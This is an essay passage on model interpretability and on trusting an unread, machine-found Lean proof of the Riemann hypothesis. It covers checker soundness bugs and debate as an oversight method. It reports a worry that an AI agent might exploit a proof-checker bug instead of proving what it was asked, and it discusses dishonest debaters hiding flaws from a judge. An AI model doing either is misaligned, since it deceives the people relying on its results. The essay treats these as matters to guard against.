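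However, equally accurate models can lead to different decisions about the same person, for different reasons. Rudin and colleagues measured how much several FICO models relied on each fact by scrambling it. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the boosted trees' error measure by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%. An applicant with a poor estimate might get a loan from a bank that used one model and be refused by a bank that used the other. Each bank could tell her its model's true reason, but neither could say that an accurate model had to use that reason.

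### Images, language and games

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as income or prior offences. Rudin limits the strongest claims to such data. A single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing, and a short list of rules about pixels can't tell a wolf from a husky.

Crook and colleagues argue that tasks such as writing text, recognising objects and playing Go depend on patterns too complex for anyone to write down. For decades researchers designed features for images and language by hand, with poor results. Performance improved greatly once large networks learned their own features from the data. No known small model comes close to the large ones at these tasks.

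Rudin replies that if a complex model can use a pattern, a well-designed simple model might be able to use it too. Nobody can rule this out, but people with strong incentives have tried and failed for decades, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects a small model to handle language.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in its training pictures. The network actually uses these comparisons to classify the picture, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and this is still hard to interpret. A birdwatcher can see which heads it matched but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or lighting.

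Agarwal proves in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability* that, within one formal framework, a more complex classifier can improve on any simple one in both accuracy and fairness. This result is compatible with the Rashomon argument because the improvement may be tiny, and models in the Rashomon set only have to be nearly as good as the best.

### Rules that mislead their readers

Even a model made entirely of short rules can mislead people. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) reports two common defects in the output of widely used programs that learn rules or decision trees from data.

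The first problem is that two rules can apply to the same case and give opposite answers. Suppose a bank's program learns "if the applicant owns a home, approve" and "if the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse". A homeowner who missed a payment fits both. The program has a way to break the tie, perhaps by using the rule that was right more often in the past, but that method isn't part of the rules. If the homeowner reads only the first rule, she will expect a loan she may not get.

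Siala and colleagues checked what share of the rule pairs with different answers could apply to the same case. In rule sets from Orange, a popular data-analysis program, the share was about 50% on average, and the sets averaged 175 rules. For Boomer, it was 99%. Boomer's designers intended this, because their program adds up the votes of many overlapping rules to make better predictions. Each rule is easy to read, but a reader can learn little about the final answer from a single one.

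The second defect is redundancy, meaning conditions that make no difference. In the simplest case, a rule requires an income over €3,000 and also an income over €2,000, which wastes readers' time but does little harm. Other redundant conditions can mislead them about what matters. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether an applicant has a guarantor and approves her if she does. If she doesn't, the tree approves her if she has a steady job. An applicant with a job but no guarantor would trace the path "no guarantor, steady job, approve". She might conclude that the lack of a guarantor helped her, when the job alone was enough.

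Siala and colleagues checked classification trees from scikit-learn, a standard toolkit, for conditions that were redundant because other branches covered the same cases. The analysis finished for 175 trees, and all of them had redundant conditions. On average, a third of the conditions were redundant. Redundancy was less common in trees from a program that searches for the best possible tree. Of 177 such trees, 135 had redundant conditions, and in those 135 an average of 10% of the conditions were redundant.

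If a set of rules has neither defect, the rule that applied to a person is a sufficient reason for her result, with nothing unnecessary in it. Otherwise, finding such a reason can be a hard computing problem. The CORELS list largely avoids this problem because its first three rules all predict "yes", so they can't contradict one another. Someone with five prior offences can point to the third rule and ignore the other two, but someone who gets a "no" has to check that none of the three applies.

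A computer can detect these defects fairly easily. Finding all the overlaps took just over a minute on average for Orange and less than a second for Boomer, although a few large cases ran past the one-hour limit. A toolkit could therefore warn its users about most of these defects.

### Networks with few connections

Some researchers are trying a middle course for language by training networks that are still large but easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights (the strengths of the network's connections) to zero, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each unit could then affect only a few others.

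The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping performance at a set level, and called what remained a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, a later part of the network copies the second unit's value from the position where the first was active. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers disabled everything outside the circuits, but performance fell sharply when they disabled only the circuits.

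Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the model made that mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. Correctly predicting a new mistake is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of the circuit.

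Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but the researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

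Researchers tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that people could study the first to learn about the second. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the corresponding change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to output the other type. But a sparse model used this way is again a stand-in, and someone has to test how well it matches the original.

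*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. In Lipton's terms, this makes sparse transformers more decomposable, but a person still can't work through millions of weights to reach an answer.

### When simplicity costs accuracy

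Using a simple model is most likely to reduce accuracy when the inputs are raw, such as pixels, sounds or words, and the model has to learn its own concepts. It is less likely to do so when people have already defined the concepts and recorded them in a table. Even then, a complex model may be more accurate if there are many records and little noise, because it can learn fine distinctions that a short list of rules leaves out.

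The accuracy gap between the simple and complex models depends on how people measure accuracy. For the houses near Seattle, the gap was about one point over all predictions and seven points among the houses that assessors would visit. The gap also depends on which simple models people try. One sentence can describe the system that approves anyone with an even number of yeses among 20 answers, but if the answers are random, a decision tree that uses only 19 of them does no better than guessing.

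Some apparent conflicts between accuracy and simplicity arise because researchers put too little effort into the simple model. Rudin notes that older methods for learning rules choose them one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Researchers also tend to tune their own new method more carefully than the simple ones they compare it with. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, still describe the trade-off as common, but they propose using sophisticated algorithms to search for simple models, as CORELS does.

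Being able to read a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

Rudin suggests that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report how accurate simple models are on the same task. A bank might then have to disclose that its black box classifies 74% of applicants correctly and that a list of five rules classifies 73% correctly. For every 10,000 applicants, the black box would make about 100 fewer mistakes, and the bank would have to argue that this was worth more than letting all 10,000 check their own results.

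## Can a derivation be trusted if no person has read it?

Sometimes no readable model is adequate, and the derivation behind a conclusion is too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians faced an extreme case on 20 November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's language model Claude. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

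Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note and published the proof only as code for the proof checker Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. The code has no comments, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading them all would take a person more than 16 years at ten seconds a line, eight hours every day.

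One day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct.

### How a proof checker works

In Lean, a proved rule takes proofs as input and returns a proof. The bank's second rule would take a proof that the loan is a strain and a proof that the applicant has no guarantor, and return a proof that the application is high-risk. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, compares what the rule requires with what the derivation supplies. If the derivation supplies a proof that the applicant has no job where the rule requires a proof that she has no guarantor, the kernel rejects it. The kernel repeats these comparisons until it has traced every claim back to definitions and axioms.

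Each comparison involves only one step and the results it uses, so checking a longer proof takes more computing time but no more insight. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether Claude found it by guessing, by searching or after thousands of dead ends.

The finished Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a 62-gigabyte file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the running time of each check. One checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

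### The four checks

A claim that the kernel accepted a derivation is not enough by itself to make the derivation trustworthy. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained why eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which lists four questions to ask about any such claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

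1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Alpöge used a definition that was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory and in Lean had examined it.
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can turn all the files into a complete proof without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not another one with the same name? Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code and found that they matched.
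4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. The export contains only data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

The second check can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic gave Buzzard a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

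Sutherland also looked for hidden assumptions. A dishonest author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for this proof it listed only the three standard ones that Mathlib uses throughout. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, which justifies precautions that may seem excessive for a colleague's work.

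No checker rejected anything, but there were a few problems. Five of the 175,187 files exceeded one checker's limit on steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two checkers could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, so they gave no verdict. Some of the slowest runs had not finished when the communities published their statement. Rubinstein reports that a much shorter version of the proof, with identical theorem statements, passed every check on 26 November.

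### Why someone still has to read the statement

A checker can't determine whether a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because once the proof succeeds, nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

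The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean fits on two lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. (The function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean needs every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) The definition of the zeta function takes more reading, but it belongs to a library that many people use and have checked.

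Other statements are much longer. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a type of algebraic structure, needs about 5,600 crucial lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all its definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it.

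That evidence guards against only some mistakes. If the formal list had left out a group, the theorem would have been false, so no valid proof could exist. But if an entry had been too broad, the theorem would have been weaker than intended but still provable.

A reader also has to compare the code with the announcement. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved more than this, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have thought that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

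### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

The checker itself may be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture was false. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception, and Kumar's proof did not contain one.

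*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel sometimes builds an auxiliary definition while checking another one. Any part of the original definition that had no effect on the auxiliary one dropped out, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a malformed expression in that part and use it to derive a contradiction. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so they could make a kernel with this bug accept a proof of anything.

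Checking the proof with a second program should have exposed the problem. The second checker, nanoda, examined the expression that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in nanoda let the malformed expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the report on the kernel, but Kumar's proof had passed an older version. Lean's developers produced a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving the report.

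Opinions differ on what the episode means for independent checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere. When the kernel finally failed, so did the second checker. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several more kernel bugs, which an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped to find, and nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker does catch many errors, but it gives less protection against an attacker who can search for a matching pair of bugs, which AI systems have become very good at doing.

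### Checkers with a proof of their own

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof it had been asked for. He had not seen an agent do this without being told to, but Lean's developers decided they needed checkers that came with a proof of their own correctness. Breitner built one with Claude called con-leche, which is the fast checker in Sutherland's list.

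In rough outline, the proof about con-leche works by interpreting each Lean expression as a set, in the sense of ordinary set theory, and each proof step as a claim about those sets. Breitner's team then shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, all the theorems are true under this interpretation. A contradiction can't be true of any sets, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. The argument rules out programming mistakes in the checking method as well as flaws in Lean's logic.

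De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof does not rule out every error. It assumes that set theory is consistent, and the compiler that compiles con-leche may have bugs. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both compilers in the same way to go unnoticed.

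The argument is also circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. The kernel had bugs in the summer and may have more. But this would matter only if the proof about con-leche depended on one of those bugs, con-leche contained a real mistake, and the Riemann proof relied on that mistake without any of the other checkers detecting it. Nobody can prove that this hasn't happened, but it is much less likely than an error in a long proof that a few human referees have read. The assumption about set theory is not a special weakness, since an inconsistency there would undermine most of modern mathematics.

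### Tymoczko's argument

Philosophers have argued about unread proofs since Appel and Haken's work on the four-colour theorem. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko proposed that a proof must be convincing, surveyable and expressible in formal logic. He accepted that the theorem was true but thought its proof was not surveyable. He called the computer's part a gap filled by "a well-thought-out experiment".

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), by Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey, identifies the premise on which his argument turns. It can be set out like this:

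1. The computer reported that every arrangement on Appel and Haken's list had the required property.
2. When the computer reports such a thing, it is true.
3. So every arrangement has the property, and the theorem follows by ordinary mathematics.

The second premise concerns the reliability of a piece of equipment, which people can know only from experience, as they know that a thermometer works. Tymoczko concluded that knowledge of the theorem is genuine but empirical, like knowledge in physics, whereas a traditional proof justifies its conclusion by reason alone.

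Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Students fail to follow many proofs that their teachers accept, and nobody concludes that these aren't proofs. In Teller's view, people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but a proof they can't survey is still a proof. If another method can establish that it is correct, they don't need to survey it.

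Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that the second premise doesn't belong in the argument. A mathematician on the last page of a long proof relies on remembering the first page correctly. She doesn't add "my memory is reliable" as a premise, and nobody calls her theorem empirical because she relied on memory. Burge thought people could rely on a computer in the same way, as long as they had no particular reason to doubt it. His argument works best when the machine does what a person would do, only faster. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describes Appel and Haken's program as a mechanised use of ordinary human mathematical abilities.

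Claude is a harder case, since nobody can say in detail how it finds an argument. Duede and Davey agree with Burge about the four-colour theorem but don't extend his reply to the output of an opaque model. They make an exception when the model is paired with a proof checker that automates human ways of checking. The checker then justifies the conclusion, even if the model remains opaque and the proof unreadable. The Riemann proof closely fits this description.

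Burge's comparison with memory has had a weak point since the summer of 2026, because people who know about the Collatz episode have a particular reason to doubt a kernel. They answered that doubt by finding and fixing bugs and comparing several checkers, which is how experimenters establish that an instrument works. Tymoczko could fairly say that this is what he meant by "empirical". But mathematicians' trust in human referees is empirical too, since it rests partly on the referees' record.

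### Is a certified proof a proof?

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on the basis of its certification. They congratulated Alpöge and looked forward to explanations of the proof's ideas.

This fits what philosophers call the Standard View, on which an ordinary written proof is correct if it can be turned into a formal derivation. Jeremy Avigad, a prominent defender of the view, holds that an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has such a derivation. On this view, Alpöge has supplied the formal derivation that ordinary proofs leave unwritten.

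De Toffoli and Duede disagree in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs have been useful in mathematics because people could understand and share them. A reader doesn't have to take anyone's word for a result, since in principle she can go through the proof herself. A proof also gives other mathematicians ideas they can use. They accept that formal proofs are widely regarded as the ideal, but suggest that the flood of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

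Their point about relying on someone's word is only partly convincing here. According to Sutherland, anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the Riemann proof and run con-leche on it in under four minutes on a 64-thread machine. That person has to trust a program and a computer, but not Alpöge, Anthropic or the Lean community. Very few readers of a 200-page journal article could check it as independently.

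The point about ideas is stronger, and better checkers would not address it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further, arguing that a proof need not be formalisable to be valuable, since some mistaken attempts at proofs have been exceptionally fruitful. They also argue that being formalisable is not enough, because mathematicians want methods and concepts as well as verdicts. They draw on a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle correctly answers every mathematical question. Rav thought the oracle would ruin mathematics, because people develop new ideas mainly while searching for proofs.

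Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That seems too strong for the Riemann hypothesis. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume it, and a mathematician who proved one of those results needs only to know that the hypothesis is true, which the certified proof establishes. The proof is much less useful to someone who wants to know why the zeros lie on a line.

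Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call a proof, as Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge some philosophers have said. People can decide whether to rely on a derivation's conclusion without agreeing on whether to call it a proof.

### What carries over to a loan

A bank could have a proof checker verify the derivation of every recommendation, even when it runs to a billion steps. An applicant would then know that the decision to refuse her followed from the bank's rules and the recorded facts, but not whether the rules were reasonable or the facts were true.

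Suppose a clerk enters an applicant's income as €2,000 when it is €2,600. Her repayments are €900, so the system calculates a ratio of 45% and refuses her the loan. The true ratio is about 35%, and she should have been approved. Every step of the derivation is valid, so the checker accepts it. A checker would also have accepted the false debts raised by Australia's robodebt system wherever they came from legal errors in the code rather than faulty arithmetic.

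The Riemann proof avoids both problems because it uses no facts about the world and rests on three axioms that nearly all mathematicians accept. The bank's 40% limit is not as widely accepted. Another danger is that rules can contradict each other, as the bank's two rules about bankrupts and guarantors do. An ordinary checker will then accept derivations of both refusal and approval for the same person.

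Some of the four checks would still be useful to a bank. An auditor could confirm that the checked conclusion concerns the right applicant and the rules in force that day. This matters if half the rules change in a year, as XCON's did. The list of axioms may be the most useful idea to borrow. A derivation with a million steps can depend on only a dozen rules and facts. The bank could show the applicant those dozen, and she could look for a wrong figure or an unreasonable rule without reading any of the steps.

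### Testing a few places in a long argument

A proof checker still goes through every step. Reading a random sample is no substitute, because one wrong line is enough to invalidate a proof. If one of the 17 million lines were wrong, someone who read 100 at random would find it about once in 174,000 attempts.

One way to check a proof from a small sample is to rewrite it so that any error spreads through the text. In 1992 a group including Sanjeev Arora and Madhu Sudan showed that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols. A correct proof rewritten this way always passes. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, any text offered as one fails each test at least half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent tests is less than one in a million.

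Another way to check a claim is to question whoever made it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this method, called an interactive proof, in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a verifier who can do only short calculations and chooses some of the questions at random.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many kinds of applicant the bank refuses. Let s be 1 if the loan is a strain and 0 if not, and let g be 1 if there is a guarantor and 0 if not. The bank's rule is s × (1 − g), which equals 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Only one of the four combinations of s and g leads to refusal (s = 1, g = 0), but suppose the bank's program reports two.

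1. The regulator requests a formula in s for the total over both values of g. The true formula is s, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The program sends 2s instead, whose values add up to 2.
2. The regulator picks a random number for s, say 7. The false formula gives 14 and the true one would give 7. The program now has to defend 14 as the total of 7 × (1 − g) over both values of g.
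3. It sends 14 × (1 − g), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 14.
4. The regulator picks a random number for g, say 5. The program's formula gives −56. The regulator puts s = 7 and g = 5 into the bank's actual rule and gets −28, so the report was false.

No applicant has a "strain" of 7, but such strange values are useful because a false formula that matches the true one at one number will differ from it at nearly all others. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the regulator draws from a billion numbers, a false formula has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing a round. More complicated rules produce curves that can cross more often, but the chance stays tiny if the range of numbers is large enough.

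With 30 conditions, the prover has to sum over more than a billion combinations, but the regulator needs only 30 rounds and one calculation with the rule itself. Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that conversations like this can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. The regulator needs the bank's actual rule as an exact formula, though, and learns how many combinations lead to refusal but not whether any of those refusals is fair.

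### Debate in front of a limited judge

The judge's work can become even simpler if two provers oppose each other. Suppose the bank's program and a borrower's program give different balances for a mortgage after 360 months. The judge compares their balances after 180 months. If these differ, the mistake is in the first half, because both programs started from the same loan. If they match, it is in the second half. After at most nine halvings, only a single month is in dispute, and the judge adds the interest and subtracts the payment to see which program is right. A derivation of a billion steps would need 30 halvings.

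This method works if at least one program is right and can redo the whole calculation. *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed extending the idea to questions that need human judgement. Two AI systems argue for different answers and attack each other's claims until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two opponents, each arguing for a different digit, chose them.

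Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that, in trials with people, a debater could make a bad argument out of many plausible steps, with a flaw that neither side could locate. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only 37%. The honest opponent can say that there is probably a mistake somewhere but can't point to it, and a judge who examines a few steps will probably find them sound. This can't happen in the mortgage dispute, because the honest program can recalculate every month.

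Later theory deals with parts of the problem. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computing, even if the dishonest side has vastly more. Their method assumes that the question can be broken down into steps the honest side can carry out, some of which use human judgement. In 2025 the same three turned to arguments with hidden flaws. One system splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other doesn't have to find the flaw but gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The first system then picks a probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues about that claim.

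The 2025 guarantee applies only to arguments whose conclusions barely change when the probabilities of their parts shift slightly. The 1,000-step chain fails this condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. A long derivation in which every step is essential fails for the same reason, so it still needs a checker that tests every step.

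Experiments have given mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading two rounds of arguments did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were correct 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help.

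Those judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. The judge of a long derivation may have every fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

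Two opposing programs and a patient judge would be enough to settle a dispute about a loan calculation. A debate may also reduce a dispute about whether a prisoner is "dangerous" to a small question, such as how much weight one old offence deserves, but the result is only as good as the judge's answer to that question.

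## Can a long derivation be made understandable without losing accuracy?

A certificate from a proof checker shows that a conclusion follows from the rules, but people may still want to know why. Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, traces the problem to the purpose of systems such as Lean, whose developers mainly want to certify results and treat communicating ideas as secondary. Farmer roughly estimates that at most 1% of the people who work with mathematics use such a system. He proposes keeping the precise formal language but letting authors write ordinary proofs in it, without formally proving every detail. These proofs should suit readers better, but they would not come with a certificate.

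Dividing a long derivation into small, exact pieces may make it understandable without losing accuracy. Rao's theorem rules out short summaries that predict everything a complex system does, but it doesn't rule out this kind of division. The difficulty is finding pieces that a reader can use.

### Reading the lemmas and trusting their proofs

Mathematicians rarely read every proof that a result depends on. They accept a lemma as stated and read its proof only if they doubt it or want to learn from it. A refused borrower could do the same with the bank's three steps, accepting that she has no guarantor and recalculating only the 45%. If a checker has accepted the whole derivation, she doesn't need to trust the bank about the parts she hasn't read.

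The Riemann proof was a hard test of this method, because the 17 million lines that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified came with no guide for readers. Volunteers began making maps on the day of the release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and also gives the gist, which goes roughly like this:

1. A certain sum over the prime numbers stays below a ceiling that grows only slightly faster than √x. This holds throughout stretches arbitrarily far along the number line, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), as from 10,000 to 1,000,000.
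2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the sum would have to break through the ceiling in one of those stretches. So there is no such zero.
3. The nontrivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

Two checkers separately accepted the argument from step 1 to the hypothesis, taking step 1 as an assumption. A reader can therefore rely on the full certificate for step 1 and study the other two steps as fairly standard analysis. But step 1 is the hard part of the proof. It uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For x = 1,000,000, a chain has about 1,000 lifts.

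Rubinstein has begun to explain this part. Within two days of the release, he had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces a bound on a sum over prime powers to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so readers still depend on the Lean code for them.

If a hypothesis in the guide is slightly stronger than the Lean theorem it stands for, the guide has a gap that the certificate doesn't cover. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the code for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof differed by a single derivative. An expert therefore has to compare the thirteen statements with the code, which is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

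Other maps cover the whole proof but are less reliable. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* draws each file as a rectangle, coloured by the field of mathematics a program predicted for it. The predictions agree with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields, using little more than the names of files and results. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to an even division among 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined steps in different fields. Zador warns readers that the map was generated automatically and that its author is not a mathematician. Maps like these can help people decide which specialists to ask, but nobody could follow the argument from them.

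Encouragingly, the treemap shows that the longest chain of files in which each depends on the next is only 203 files long. A reader who doubts a claim can open the file behind it, pick the dependency she trusts least, and repeat. She will reach Lean's standard library after about 203 files at most, or roughly 20,000 lines at their average length, but she has to trust the checker for every dependency she doesn't follow.

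### Rewriting the proof

A reader who takes lemmas as given leaves the derivation unchanged. Another option is to replace it with a shorter one, but this can be difficult. The Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes how volunteers tried to trim the Riemann proof by deleting everything its final theorems didn't use. They could have removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. An expert who knows those theories could skip them, but would still have more than a million lines to read.

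On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite of the proof. The new version has about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in 26 eight-hour days instead of 16 years, although each line may now take longer. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer. More people can therefore check it themselves.

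The rewrite lost no accuracy, since it proves the same theorems and passed every check. But its makers recommend a more readable edition to readers, with explanations and guides. That edition has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the shortest version.

A rewritten proof is a different derivation of the same theorem, so, like REX's account of the dam, it can show why a conclusion holds but not which steps the original system took.

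### Trying a proof on an example

Readers often understand a general step better after trying it on particular numbers. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does the arithmetic for the reader. A language model translates a written proof into Lean, and another links each written sentence to the corresponding code. When the reader picks a number, the tool runs the Lean proof on it and shows the result at every step.

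One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. The usual proof writes x² − 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1) and notes that both factors are greater than 1. For x = 5, this gives 24 = 4 × 6. If the reader tries x = 2, she gets 3 = 1 × 3, and the argument fails because one factor is 1. The tool marks the statements that fail, so she can see why the theorem excludes 2. She can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it came from.

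In a test with sixteen people, those who used the tool gave more correct and more detailed answers about proofs than those who had the written proof and a chatbot, and an instructor preferred the tool users' descriptions. The tool handles only short algebraic proofs of the kind taught in a first course. The checker also doesn't test whether the links between sentences and code are right, so a valid calculation could be attached to the wrong sentence.

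### Putting the easy steps first

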